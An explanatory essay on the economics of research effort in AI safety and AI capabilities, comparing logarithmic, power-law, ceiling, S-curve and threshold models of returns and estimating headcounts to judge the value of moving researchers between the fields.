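# Returns to research effort in AI safety and AI capabilities, and the value of moving researchers between them

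## What is being compared when a researcher moves from capabilities to safety?

Returns to research effort are the extra progress a field gets from extra people, money or computation. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computation. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm at a given level of capability. A research field usually makes less progress per person as more people join it, but how fast progress per person falls is disputed. That rate affects how much good it does to persuade a capabilities researcher to move to safety, to bring someone new into safety, or to have fewer people building more capable systems.

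If a capabilities researcher at an AI company moves to a safety team, that is a reallocation. If she stays where she is and the safety team hires a biologist from outside both fields, that is an expansion. If she quits AI for a job in a bank, that is a departure, and capabilities loses a researcher without safety gaining one.

Write n_s for the number of safety researchers, n_c for the number of capabilities researchers, and V(n_s, n_c) for how well things turn out with those numbers at work. V can be any measure one cares about, such as the probability that advanced AI arrives without a catastrophe. Then:

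```
reallocation    V(n_s + 1, n_c − 1) − V(n_s, n_c)
  = expansion   V(n_s + 1, n_c)     − V(n_s, n_c)
  + departure   V(n_s + 1, n_c − 1) − V(n_s + 1, n_c)
```

The middle terms cancel, so the equation holds for any V. (Strictly, the departure happens in a world that already has one more safety researcher, but in fields of this size that should make almost no difference.) The value of moving a researcher therefore depends on two slopes: how V changes with one more person in safety, and how it changes with one fewer in capabilities.

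Suppose an extra safety researcher is worth 3 units. If each capabilities researcher does 1 unit of harm by bringing dangerous systems closer, moving one to safety is worth 4. If each does 2 units of good by bringing useful medicines closer, the move is worth only 1. Two people can therefore agree on the value of safety research and still disagree about whether moving a capabilities researcher into it is better than hiring a biologist to do it. These figures assume that nobody replaces the researcher who moves and that she would be as good at safety work as the biologist.

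### Which work belongs to which field

Safety research includes interpretability, which examines a model's inner workings to find out what drives its behaviour. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists detecting hidden goals among interpretability's uses. Safety research also includes anomaly detection, which means building tools that flag when a system behaves oddly or meets an unfamiliar situation. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas: monitoring, which includes anomaly detection; robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual conditions); alignment (making the models themselves less hazardous); and systemic safety (reducing risks in the wider system, such as malicious use).

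The clearest example of capabilities research is scaling, in which a company trains models with more computation, more data and better algorithms. A person familiar with OpenAI's research described its language model work in those terms in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Another example is efficiency work, such as a training method that reaches the same test score with half the chips.

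Some work counts as both safety and capabilities research, because both definitions depend on what the work is meant to do and a single project can have two aims. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes harmful answers rarer and also makes the chatbot a better product. Economists use the term "spillover" for progress in one field that is a by-product of work in another. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that naive attempts to improve safety can backfire. They want researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and the name of a researcher's team is weak evidence of whether their work does that.

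### Effort, marginal return and elasticity

Effort here means the number of full-time-equivalent researchers working at one time, so two half-time researchers count as one. This measure leaves out computation, which matters a great deal in AI. How much the omission distorts the comparison depends on how easily computation can substitute for researchers (the elasticity of substitution).

If 10 researchers in a laboratory produce 50 useful results a year and an eleventh raises the total to 53, the average is still almost 5 results per researcher. But the marginal return, the extra progress from one more unit of effort, is only 3. The decision to hire the eleventh should be based on the marginal return.

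Elasticity expresses the same fact in percentages, as the percentage change in output when an input rises by one per cent. The laboratory's staff grew by 10 per cent and its output by 6 per cent, which gives an elasticity of 0.6. Percentages let us compare fields of very different sizes. If the elasticity were 0.6 in both a safety field of 1,000 people and a capabilities field of 10,000, adding one safety researcher would raise safety output by 0.06 per cent, while removing one capabilities researcher would lower capabilities output by 0.006 per cent.

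That tenfold gap comes from size alone, and it is a large part of why people find it plausible that effort does more in the smaller field. It doesn't settle the question, because the elasticities may differ and one per cent more safety research may not be worth the same as one per cent less capabilities research. If the reduction in capabilities research were worth ten times the increase in safety research, the advantage would disappear.

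### Crowding and depletion

Returns diminish for two reasons that people often conflate. Crowding means that each person produces less when many work at the same time, because they duplicate each other's experiments, spend more time in meetings, and compete for the same machines and supervisors. Depletion means that progress becomes harder because the easier discoveries have already been made.

AI researchers often compete for computing power. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company told The Irish Times that those who did not work on language models were often refused or given too little to validate their research. Some of this reflects the company's priorities and would happen at any staff size, but each additional researcher who needs credits increases the competition for them. In safety, supervision seems to be the scarce resource,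 since there are many junior applicants but senior people who could guide them are hard to hire.

The exponent λ measures crowding in safety research, and λ_c measures it in capabilities research. A group of n people does as much work as n^λ people would if they never got in each other's way. There is no loss when λ = 1, but when λ = 0.5, a group four times as large does only twice the work.

Crowding depends on how many people work at once, while depletion depends on the total work done. Suppose a field has 200 researcher-years to use, either as 100 people for two years or as 200 people for one. If depletion is the only problem, both schedules produce the same progress, because the total effort and the stock of discoveries are the same. If crowding is the only problem and λ is 0.5, the smaller team does 10 units of work a year and finishes with 20, while the larger team finishes its single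 year with about 14. The smaller team makes about 40 per cent more progress with the same labour but takes twice as long.

Crowding eases when researchers leave or when the field gets more machines and supervisors, but depletion remains even if everyone leaves. A new field can be crowded while it still has many easy discoveries left.

The argument that another person adds a lot to safety because the field is small could be about crowding or depletion. Crowding depends on how many people work in the field today, while depletion depends on all the work the field has ever done. The logarithmic curve describes depletion, since its marginal return is inversely proportional to the resources already used. A tenfold gap in today's headcount implies a tenfold gap in accumulated work only if the two fields have grown at the same rate, and there is no particular reason to think they have.

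### Levels and rates of progress

"Progress" can mean how far a field has got by a given date, which is a level, or how much it adds each year, which is a rate. Suppose the eleventh researcher in the laboratory stays for one year and then leaves. The rate rises from 50 to 53 results a year, then drops back to 50. The level remains 3 results higher from then on, unless the other ten would have found the same 3 results later anyway, in which case she only brought them forward.

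For capabilities, the quantity of interest is often the date when the field reaches a given level. The delay elasticity, δ, is the percentage by which the time to a given capability lengthens when capabilities effort falls by one per cent. Suppose a capability is ten years away, the field has a constant 10,000 researchers, and δ is 1. Removing one researcher for the whole period lengthens the wait by 0.01 per cent, or about nine hours. Crowding shortens this delay, because losing one researcher from a crowded field reduces its output by less.

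Depletion does not change the nine-hour figure. Reaching the capability takes a fixed number of researcher-years, however hard the last ones are, and one person in 10,000 supplies 0.01 per cent of the yearly flow. An argument that treats depletion as crowding will therefore get the effect of a researcher's departure wrong.

Safety arguably depends most on how far safety research has progressed when a dangerous capability arrives. A researcher who leaves capabilities work can therefore help safety even without joining the field, by giving the people already in it a little more time before then.

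A level also needs a unit, and the choice of unit can make returns look constant or steeply diminishing. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "nines of reliability", in which a system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three. Going from one nine to two cuts the failure rate by 9 percentage points, and going from two to three cuts it by 0.9. If both steps took the same labour, returns would be constant in nines but would fall tenfold in percentage points.

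Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that returns to further nines do not diminish steeply where a failure would be permanent, because each nine makes such a failure ten times less likely. This is a reasonable claim about the value of a nine, but it has no bearing on how many researchers it takes to achieve one.

### How many people work in each field

There is no register of safety researchers, so their number has to be estimated. An organisation-by-organisation tally from 2025 comes to about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, compared with an estimate of 400 in total for 2022. The figures are based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and involve a good deal of guessing about which staff actually work on safety.

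The tally's most likely error is an undercount, because it misses many groups in China and academics who do safety research without calling it that. It also overcounts in places, since a few of the listed institutes work mostly on other questions. Part of the rise since 2022 comes from finding organisations that the earlier estimate had missed. If technical safety has kept growing at 21 per cent a year, the rate that fits the tally's data, it had a little over 700 people by the autumn of 2026.

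The numbers for the big companies look especially unreliable. The tally lists 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, a total of 85. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column published in Mint, gives a much higher figure of 373 people at those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI. Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, found them by searching LinkedIn, company websites and news articles.

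Glass.ai used a broad definition that included security work, efforts to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, temporary fellows, and people paid to report flaws through bug bounty schemes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low, but all three declined to supply their own. Anthropic, which had 119 people on the list, said that safety is part of the work of all its key teams. Replacing the tally's 85 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the technical total for 2025 from 600 to about 900, but it would mix two definitions.

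Capabilities researchers are even harder to count, because the public figures mostly cover whole companies. Mint reports more than 11,000 employees in all roles at the same four laboratories. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. OpenAI had 4,500 earlier in the year and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of it, according to a Financial Times story cited in Mint's *AI boom?*.

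Many of these people sell software, draft contracts or run payroll. Their share may well be growing, since Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found a fast increase in go-to-market roles, the jobs that get products to customers. Headcounts are also hard to add across companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI companies, explains in its notes that its figure for Google covers only Google DeepMind. That figure can therefore leave out support staff whose equivalents at OpenAI are counted, and it may also miss people who do AI research elsewhere in Google. Any total for four laboratories also omits Meta, the Chinese developers and the universities.

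*Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, published in June 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is at the far end of the range. It estimates that the United States employed about 519,000 people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems as of March 2026. It used a machine-learning classifier to identify job postings for this work, then estimated the number of workers from a dataset of employee profiles. The definition excludes people who merely use AI tools at work, but it probably still includes many engineers who adapt existing models for a bank or a retailer, and whose departure would not delay the next frontier model.

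The worked example in later sections uses round numbers of 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers. The first is about 10% below the 2025 total for safety and about two-thirds above the technical part of that total. The second is a guess at how many people advance the frontier. It is somewhat below the total staff of the four laboratories and about 2% of CSET's figure.

On these numbers, one person's proportional effect is ten times as large in safety as in capabilities if the elasticities are equal. Counting only the 600 technical researchers raises the factor to about 17. If the true figures were 1,100 in safety and 5,000 in capabilities, it would fall to about 4.5.

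## Why might returns to research be logarithmic?

Each safety researcher supplies a larger share of the field's effort than a capabilities researcher does, but how much that is worth depends on how progress responds to effort. A common assumption is that progress follows a logarithm, so that each doubling of all the work a field has ever done adds the same amount. Write z for that total, in researcher-years. Then:

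```
progress        = a + b ln z
marginal return = b / z
```

Here a and b are constants for the field and ln is the natural logarithm. A researcher-year added to a total of 1,000 achieves a hundred times as much as one added to a total of 100,000.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

People can estimate the cost of some tasks fairly well, such as giving every child a laptop, but nobody can say even to the nearest factor of ten how much work it would take to prove the Goldbach conjecture or build an economical fusion reactor. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) proposed a simple model for problems like these. Each problem has a difficulty D, and work on it produces nothing until the total reaches D researcher-years, when the problem is completely solved. Researchers know how much work they have done but not the value of D.

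Someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude has little reason to think that D is likelier to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 than between 10,000 and 100,000. Suppose she therefore spreads her belief evenly over orders of magnitude, from a lowest plausible difficulty x to a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance that z researcher-years will be enough is the fraction of that range they cover on a logarithmic scale:

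```
chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)
```

A range from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years contains about 13.3 doublings. The probability is spread equally across them, so each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 researcher-years therefore adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but it takes a hundred times as many additional researcher-years.

The marginal return is the slope of this curve, 1/(z ln(y/x)), which is inversely proportional to z. This is the chance, estimated before any work starts, that success comes in the researcher-year after the first z. If z researcher-years have already passed without success, D must be greater than z, and the chance that the next researcher-year succeeds rises to 1/(z ln(y/z)).

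| Researcher-years so far (z) | Chance of success by then | Chance that the next one succeeds, judged at the outset | The same, after failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 46,000 |
| 100,000 | 75% | 1 in 921,000 | 1 in 230,000 |

After failure, the return falls by a factor of 6.7 over the first tenfold increase and by a factor of 5 over the next, instead of by 10 each time. This is because, in the model, a million researcher-years is always enough, so every failure brings a guaranteed success closer. If there is an even chance that the problem has no solution, the first factor becomes 8.6. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit on D. With that distribution, the chance after failure is α/z for some constant α, so it falls exactly tenfold with each tenfold increase in z.

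The even spread represents ignorance, so it stops being appropriate once people know something about the problem. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than about 30 per cent of the probability. (In the example each holds 25 per cent.) He also describes cases that fail this test. If a project includes a predictable chore that takes 1,000 units of work, the first 999 can't finish it. If a slow but sure method takes 100,000 units, much of the probability is concentrated at that level.

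The search for a COVID vaccine, which a commenter raised in a later Effective Altruism Forum discussion, is a real case of this kind. Doubling funding from $1 million to $2 million would have barely changed the chance of success, because neither sum could pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made an appreciable difference.

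The width of the range also matters. The forum user finm (2024) uses the same model in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* to warn against treating a best guess as certain. Suppose the world will put 10,000 researcher-years into a problem and the best guess is that it needs 10,500. If that guess were exactly right, another 1,000 would be enough to solve it. If difficulty is instead spread over the four orders of magnitude above, the extra 1,000 raises the chance of success by only 1 percentage point. With a narrower range, from 1,000 to 100,000, the increase is 2 percentage points.

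### A field of many problems

In the single-problem model, only expected progress is logarithmic, since the actual solution comes in one jump. A research field contains many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argues in a later post that a whole field's actual progress should also be roughly logarithmic. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are on average as valuable as easier ones, and that the benefits are not so heavy-tailed that one discovery dwarfs all the others.

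Suppose a field has ten problems that take 1 researcher-year each, ten that take 10, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000, and that all the solutions are equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, they solve ten problems in 10 researcher-years, twenty in 110, thirty in 1,110 and all forty in 11,110. Each group takes ten times as much effort as the one before and yields the same benefit, so progress rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort.

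Researchers would work from the easiest problem to the hardest if they knew how hard each problem was but not what it was worth. If they knew both, they would start with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. These ratios also span several orders of magnitude, and as long as benefits vary much less than costs, the same reasoning gives logarithmic returns over the middle of the range. If they knew neither, they might divide their effort equally among all the problems. Real researchers have partial knowledge, so Cotton-Barratt treats the best-informed and wholly ignorant cases as bounds on what a real field would do.

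Returns follow a logarithm least closely when a field works on all its problems at once. Cotton-Barratt tested this case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, the first of difficulty 1 and each 5 per cent harder than the last. The field solved 16 problems after 200 units of resources and 58 after 1,000. If returns were logarithmic, the marginal return at 1,000 units would be 1/5 of the return at 200, but in the spreadsheet it is about 1/4.

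This is because the field divides its effort among fewer problems as it solves them. Between those two points, the next problem becomes almost eight times as hard, which alone would cut the return to about 1/8. But the effort is now split among 42 unsolved problems instead of 84, so each gets twice as much, and the return falls only to about 1/4. If the field instead took the same problems one at a time, starting with the easiest, the return would fall to about 1/4.6. The difference from a logarithmic return grows as the field runs out of problems. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the return falls by a factor of 1.4, whereas a logarithm would give a factor of 2. With 200 problems instead of 100, which spreads the difficulties more widely, it falls by a factor of 1.9.

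Cotton-Barratt doubts that this distortion matters much in practice, because research in a field usually raises new questions faster than it uses up old ones. That seems right for most sciences, but it is hard to reconcile with a model that starts from a fixed list of problems. A field that keeps producing easy new questions would not be depleted in the way logarithmic returns imply.

A bigger weakness is the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across problems. A distribution can be smooth and still contain far more hard problems than easy ones. If each group in the forty-problem example were twice as large as the one before, every tenfold increase in work would yield more than the previous one, and returns would diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns do. The same would happen if harder problems tended to be more valuable. Logarithmic returns therefore follow from one plausible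 arrangement of problems, but whether safety or capabilities research has that arrangement is an empirical question. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to depart from the logarithmic curve at the beginning of a field, when they may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower.

### Rescher's argument from the history of science

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher derived the same curve in *Scientific Progress* (1978) from the observation that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources going into science grow exponentially. If resources grow at a rate g from a starting level z₀, they reach z after ln(z/z₀)/g years. A field that makes c first-rate discoveries a year has made (c/g) ln(z/z₀) of them by then, so the total grows with the logarithm of resources.

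Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) applies this to medical research. If investment grows by 3 per cent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3 per cent increase in total resources goes with an extra 0.6 months of healthy life. A doubling takes about 23 years at that rate, so it goes with about 14 months.

The data can show only a correlation. Anything that rises steadily over time will look like the logarithm of anything that grows exponentially over the same period. Medicine might have progressed just as fast with constant funding, thanks to better computers or cleaner water. Separating these explanations would require data from fields whose funding stopped growing or jumped suddenly.

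Whether returns look logarithmic also depends on the unit of output. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) discusses data on American crops, where research effort rose by a factor of between 6 and 24, depending on the measure, while soybean yields grew at a fairly constant 1 per cent a year. In percentage terms, progress was steady while effort grew exponentially, as Rescher described, but yields in bushels per acre also grew exponentially, so their relationship to effort is a power law. The same ambiguity applies to chip density. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that doubling it every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

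Rescher counts first-rate discoveries, which requires judging their quality. In a later book, *Epistemetrics*, he measured the importance of an idea partly by how often people cite it. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that authors sometimes cite a fashionable theory at length to discredit it, and that a tool with only one use can matter more than one people use every day. If the standard for "first-rate" rises as a field matures, the number of first-rate discoveries can stay flat while progress speeds up.

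As further evidence, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has risen roughly linearly while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. This is weak evidence that easy discoveries are running out, because more demanding trials or stricter regulators would produce the same pattern, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that depletion may not be the whole explanation. Counting approvals also gives a minor variant of an existing pill the same weight as the first drug for a fatal disease.

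Cotton-Barratt also points to experience curves. In many industries, each doubling of output lowers unit costs by a fixed percentage. Suppose each doubling brings one breakthrough that cuts costs by a fifth, so that costs go from 100 to 80 to 64. The number of breakthroughs then rises with the logarithm of output. But nobody has counted the breakthroughs. Cotton-Barratt infers them from costs by assuming that effort on learning is proportional to production and that the savings multiply. Both assumptions are plausible, but the logarithmic result depends mostly on them, and another rule for combining savings would imply a different curve.

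The most direct test is *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001), which compares the number of first-rate contributors to nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number of all contributors. A logarithm fitted the mature phases of both disciplines, although the relation still fluctuated a good deal from period to period. In the early phases a square root fitted better, so four times as many contributors went with twice as many first-rate ones. Returns in mathematics were constant or increasing when output was measured by new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of first-rate contributors.

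The number of eminent people is an uncertain measure of progress because eminence may be partly relative. Historians may remember only so many physicists per generation, regardless of how many there were or how much they discovered. But if the early-phase result reflects real progress, it matters for AI safety, which is a young field. If returns follow a square root, a tenfold increase in resources cuts the marginal return by a factor of about 3, compared with 10 if they are logarithmic.

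### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many people who compare causes use this curve without naming it. Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. In late 2014 Cotton-Barratt developed a quantitative version, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours later presented as its own method. With researcher-years as the resource, it reads:

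```
importance    = good done                 / % of the problem solved
tractability  = % of the problem solved   / % increase in resources
neglectedness = % increase in resources   / extra researcher-year
```

Multiplying the three lines cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra researcher-year. Tractability resembles an elasticity, except that it measures progress as a share of the whole problem rather than of the progress so far.

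As finm points out, the product of importance, tractability and neglectedness is correct by definition for any returns curve. People assume logarithmic returns when they treat importance and tractability as fixed while resources, z, grow. The marginal return is then a constant divided by z, and only a logarithm has that slope. Anyone who says that a field's neglectedness makes an extra researcher ten times as valuable, other things being equal, is therefore assuming logarithmic returns.

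Cotton-Barratt also derived these factors from the single-problem model. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), he compared doing a little extra research now with doing it a year later. He estimated the benefit of doing it now as kB/z, where B is the value of having the solution a year earlier, z is the total invested so far, and k is tractability. In the simplest case, k = p/ln(y/z), where p is the chance of a solution by the time total resources reach y.

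He applied a version of the formula to fusion power, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion from a solution, and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time cumulative spending reached 100 times its current total. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so each extra dollar would produce about $22 of benefit (0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6)). He offered the inputs as illustrations and asked for better ones.

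### Total work and today's headcount

People often measure neglectedness by the number of researchers in a field today, because headcounts are easier to find than totals. But on the logarithmic curve, returns depend on the total work done so far, so comparing headcounts can be very misleading if the fields have grown at different rates. If a field has always grown at the same rate, its total is five times the current year's work at 25 per cent annual growth, three times at 50 per cent and 11 times at 10 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that safety has 1,000 researchers and has grown at 25 per cent a year, so it has accumulated 5,000 researcher-years. If capabilities has 10,000 researchers and has grown at the same rate, it has accumulated 50,000 researcher-years, ten times as much as safety, which matches the ratio of headcounts. If capabilities has instead grown at 50 per cent, it has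 accumulated 30,000, or six times as much as safety, and at 10 per cent it has accumulated 110,000, or 22 times as much.

The fusion calculation does use current spending, because in that case an extra dollar brings the solution forward by a small fraction of a year, and the fraction depends on how much others spend each year. The formula also assumes that spending will keep growing at its past rate.

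When a problem has a deadline, the value of extra work also depends on how much work will be done in the future. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt applied the curve to AI safety and assumed that the marginal chance of success is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work done by the deadline. If the 5,000 researcher-years keep growing at 25 per cent a year and the deadline is five years away, x is about 15,000, so an extra researcher-year is worth a third of what the present total would suggest.

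This led him to give extra weight to work that would help if AI came soon, because fewer people would have had time to work on the problem. He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford for estimates. Their median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the following 50, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case as to the later one, and that the eventual total of work would be ten times as large in the later case. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

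The answer was sensitive to its inputs and assumptions. Individual guesses for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. When Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that work today attracts a proportional amount of future work, the later case came out about 50% ahead.

### How much can tractability vary?

Comparing two fields only by how much work has been done in each assumes that they are about equally tractable. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that tractability at least varies much less than people suppose. He is responding to people who hear that one cause is 300 times as large as another and reply that the larger one might be 100 times less tractable.

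Kwa's baseline is a problem that has a 10 per cent chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable gains a 1 per cent chance per doubling, so it would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to gain 10 per cent. He thinks most problems that are soluble in theory are easier than that. With a thousand times the resources, he thinks, humanity would have a much better than 10 per cent chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and few problems that easy are still both large and neglected. On this argument, most large, neglected problems that are soluble in theory would be within a factor of 10 of the baseline's tractability, in either direction.

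We can test this with the single-problem model. If the problem is certainly soluble and its difficulty is spread evenly over two orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success. If the range is eight orders of magnitude, each doubling adds 3.8 points, so tractability falls by only a factor of 4. It would take a range of 30 orders of magnitude to reduce the gain to 1 point per doubling. Cotton-Barratt had noted that difficulty rarely changes the answer his formula gives by more than a factor of ten or so, because it enters through a logarithm.

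So a very low tractability must have another cause, most obviously doubt that the problem can be solved at all. If the chance that it can be solved is 1 in 1,000, the 7.5 points per doubling in the earlier example become 0.0075, far outside Kwa's range. He makes exceptions for such problems, for those where returns are far from logarithmic, and for those that nobody has a plan for attacking, such as teleportation.

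That last exception may apply to AI safety. One commenter on Kwa's post cited Rob Bensinger's statement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, saw no promising approach to the core problem. Someone who agrees can accept Kwa's argument and still think safety research is extremely intractable. Other researchers think they have promising approaches, and Kwa's argument doesn't show who is right.

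Other commenters objected that tractability depends on where one draws the boundaries of a problem. Suppose researchers will solve AI alignment after 20 years of work. "Solve alignment" and "solve the part of alignment that will be finished tomorrow" require the same work today, but that work completes all of the second problem and almost none of the first. Problems may therefore seem similarly tractable partly because people tend to define them so that they are mostly unsolved but still within reach. Redrawing the boundaries doesn't change the framework's final answer, because a smaller problem is also less important, but it does mean that tractability can't measure how hard a field is.

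Even if Kwa is right about the factor of 100, safety and capabilities could still differ a lot in tractability. For example, if safety has a tenth as much accumulated work as capabilities but is a twentieth as tractable, an extra researcher-year solves half as large a share of the safety problem as of the capabilities problem.

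## What other shapes could the returns take?

On a logarithmic curve, ten times as much accumulated work cuts the value of the next researcher-year to a tenth. Other curves give very different figures, and on some the next researcher-year is worth more in the field that has already had more work. In the formulas below, z is again a field's total work in researcher-years, and the other letters are constants that vary by field.

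### Constant returns and power laws

```
linear       progress = b z       marginal return = b
power law    progress = b z^p     marginal return = b p z^(p − 1)
```

Returns are linear when each task is much like the last and the supply of tasks is nearly unlimited, as when people check a chatbot's answers for errors. The next person achieves as much as the average person before her, so the amount of work already done doesn't help her decide where to work. According to the EA Forum entry *diminishing returns*, Michael Dickens argues that work on existential risk shows no detectable diminishing returns. This is weak evidence for linear returns, because a moderate decline is hard to detect in a field that has grown only a little. If p is 0.7, doubling the total work lowers the marginal return by just 19 per cent.

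Under a power law with an exponent p between 0 and 1, returns diminish, but more slowly than under a logarithm. *Against neglectedness*, an essay that criticises how 80,000 Hours compares causes, proposes this curve. In the notation used here, the next researcher-year adds (z + 1)^p − z^p. If p is 0.5, that is 0.016 units after 1,000 researcher-years and 0.005 after 10,000. The essay suggests estimating the exponent from several points in a field's history. For example, a field that had solved 10 per cent of its problem after 1,000 researcher-years and 20 per cent after 4,000 would have an exponent of 0.5, since four times the work doubled the progress. Early progress in mathematics and physics may have fitted a square root better than a logarithm.

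The straight line and the logarithm are the two ends of this family. When p is 1, the marginal return is constant, and as p approaches 0, it becomes proportional to 1/z, as on the logarithmic curve.

### Ceilings

```
progress = C (1 − e^(−z/k))      marginal return = (C/k) e^(−z/k)
```

Some fields can run out of things to find. There are only so many large asteroids that could hit the Earth, and the more of them astronomers have catalogued, the longer it takes to find another. On this curve, C is the total amount there is to find, and k is the amount of work needed to find 63 per cent of it. The next person's contribution is proportional to what is left to find.

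How steeply marginal returns fall depends on the field's starting size. Growing from k/10 to k researcher-years cuts the marginal return to 0.41 of its starting value, a smaller drop than under logarithmic returns, while growing from k/2 to 5k cuts it to 0.01.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines solvability, its name for tractability, in two ways that imply different returns. In one place it is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. If that fraction is constant, returns are logarithmic. Elsewhere it is the fraction of the *remaining* problem, and if that is constant, progress levels off. The difference hardly matters for a hard problem. If each doubling solves 10 per cent of what remains, a tenfold increase in work cuts the marginal return to 0.07 of its original level, compared with 0.10 under logarithmic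 returns. But if each doubling solves half of what remains, the marginal return falls to 0.01.

### S-curves

```
progress = C z² / (z² + h²)      marginal return = 2 C h² z / (z² + h²)²
```

Here h is the work needed to get halfway. The marginal return rises until z is a little under 0.6h, then falls.

Donny Feng argues in an EA Forum post that most real cases look like this, with lag, growth and maturity phases. Early effort may go into infrastructure or legislation that yields nothing until it is complete, people get better at the work with practice, and some results, such as technical standards, are worth more once others adopt them. Feng expects diminishing returns where contributions are separate and simply add up, as with handing out bed nets. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld 2017), quoted in a comment on *A cause can be too neglected*, also suggests that many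 interventions begin with increasing returns, as people learn, specialise and gain economies of scale.

If returns follow an S-curve, one more researcher can achieve more in the larger field. If safety and capabilities had both always grown at 25 per cent a year, their totals would be 5,000 and 50,000 researcher-years. Suppose both follow the curve above with h at 50,000. Safety has then solved 1 per cent of its problem and capabilities 50 per cent. The next researcher-year solves about 1/255,000 of the problem in safety and 1/100,000 in capabilities, so it achieves two and a half times as much in capabilities, even though that field has ten times the accumulated work.

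Feng's main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity. Feng concludes that solar looks crowded but is only starting its growth phase, and that more money would therefore still speed up cost declines and adoption.

This doesn't establish increasing returns, because growth that follows an S-curve over time may not follow one as effort increases. Suppose total investment doubles every year, and solar's share of electricity also doubles every year while it is small and then levels off. The share traces an S when plotted against time, but when plotted against total investment it rises in a straight line and then flattens, so no dollar achieves more than the one before it. To show increasing returns, one would have to find that a given sum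 bought more in later years because of the earlier spending.

### Thresholds

```
progress = 0 while z < D,      C once z ≥ D
```

A threshold is the extreme case of an S-curve, where work yields nothing until the total reaches D and then yields everything. *Against neglectedness* calls causes close to this "clustered value problems". Its examples include eradicating a disease, cold fusion, a space elevator, and AI safety if any flaw in an AI's programming could cause disaster.

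The essay argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to such problems. Even if people do the easy parts first, someone has to do the hard parts too, and the last hour of work is worth nothing without the first. Every hour therefore contributes equally to the result.

That is true of the work within one problem, but the size of the field still matters because an extra person also brings the finish forward. If 1,000 people are working on a problem, one additional researcher-year saves a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. With 10,000 people, it saves about 53 minutes. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth ten times as much in the smaller field, even without diminishing returns, provided that both fields will eventually finish and that finishing an hour earlier is worth the same in each. If there is a deadline, as there may be for safety research, extra work is worth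 something only if it makes the difference between meeting it and missing it.

### What uncertainty does to a threshold

Nobody knows where the threshold for AI safety lies, if there is one. The expected value of the next researcher-year is therefore C multiplied by the chance that it reaches the threshold, so the shape of the expected curve depends on people's beliefs about D.

If our belief about how much work a problem needs is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, the chance of solving it grows with the logarithm of the work done, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem. The chance grows in a straight line if we think the total is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100,000 researcher-years, because each researcher-year then has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of being the last one needed.

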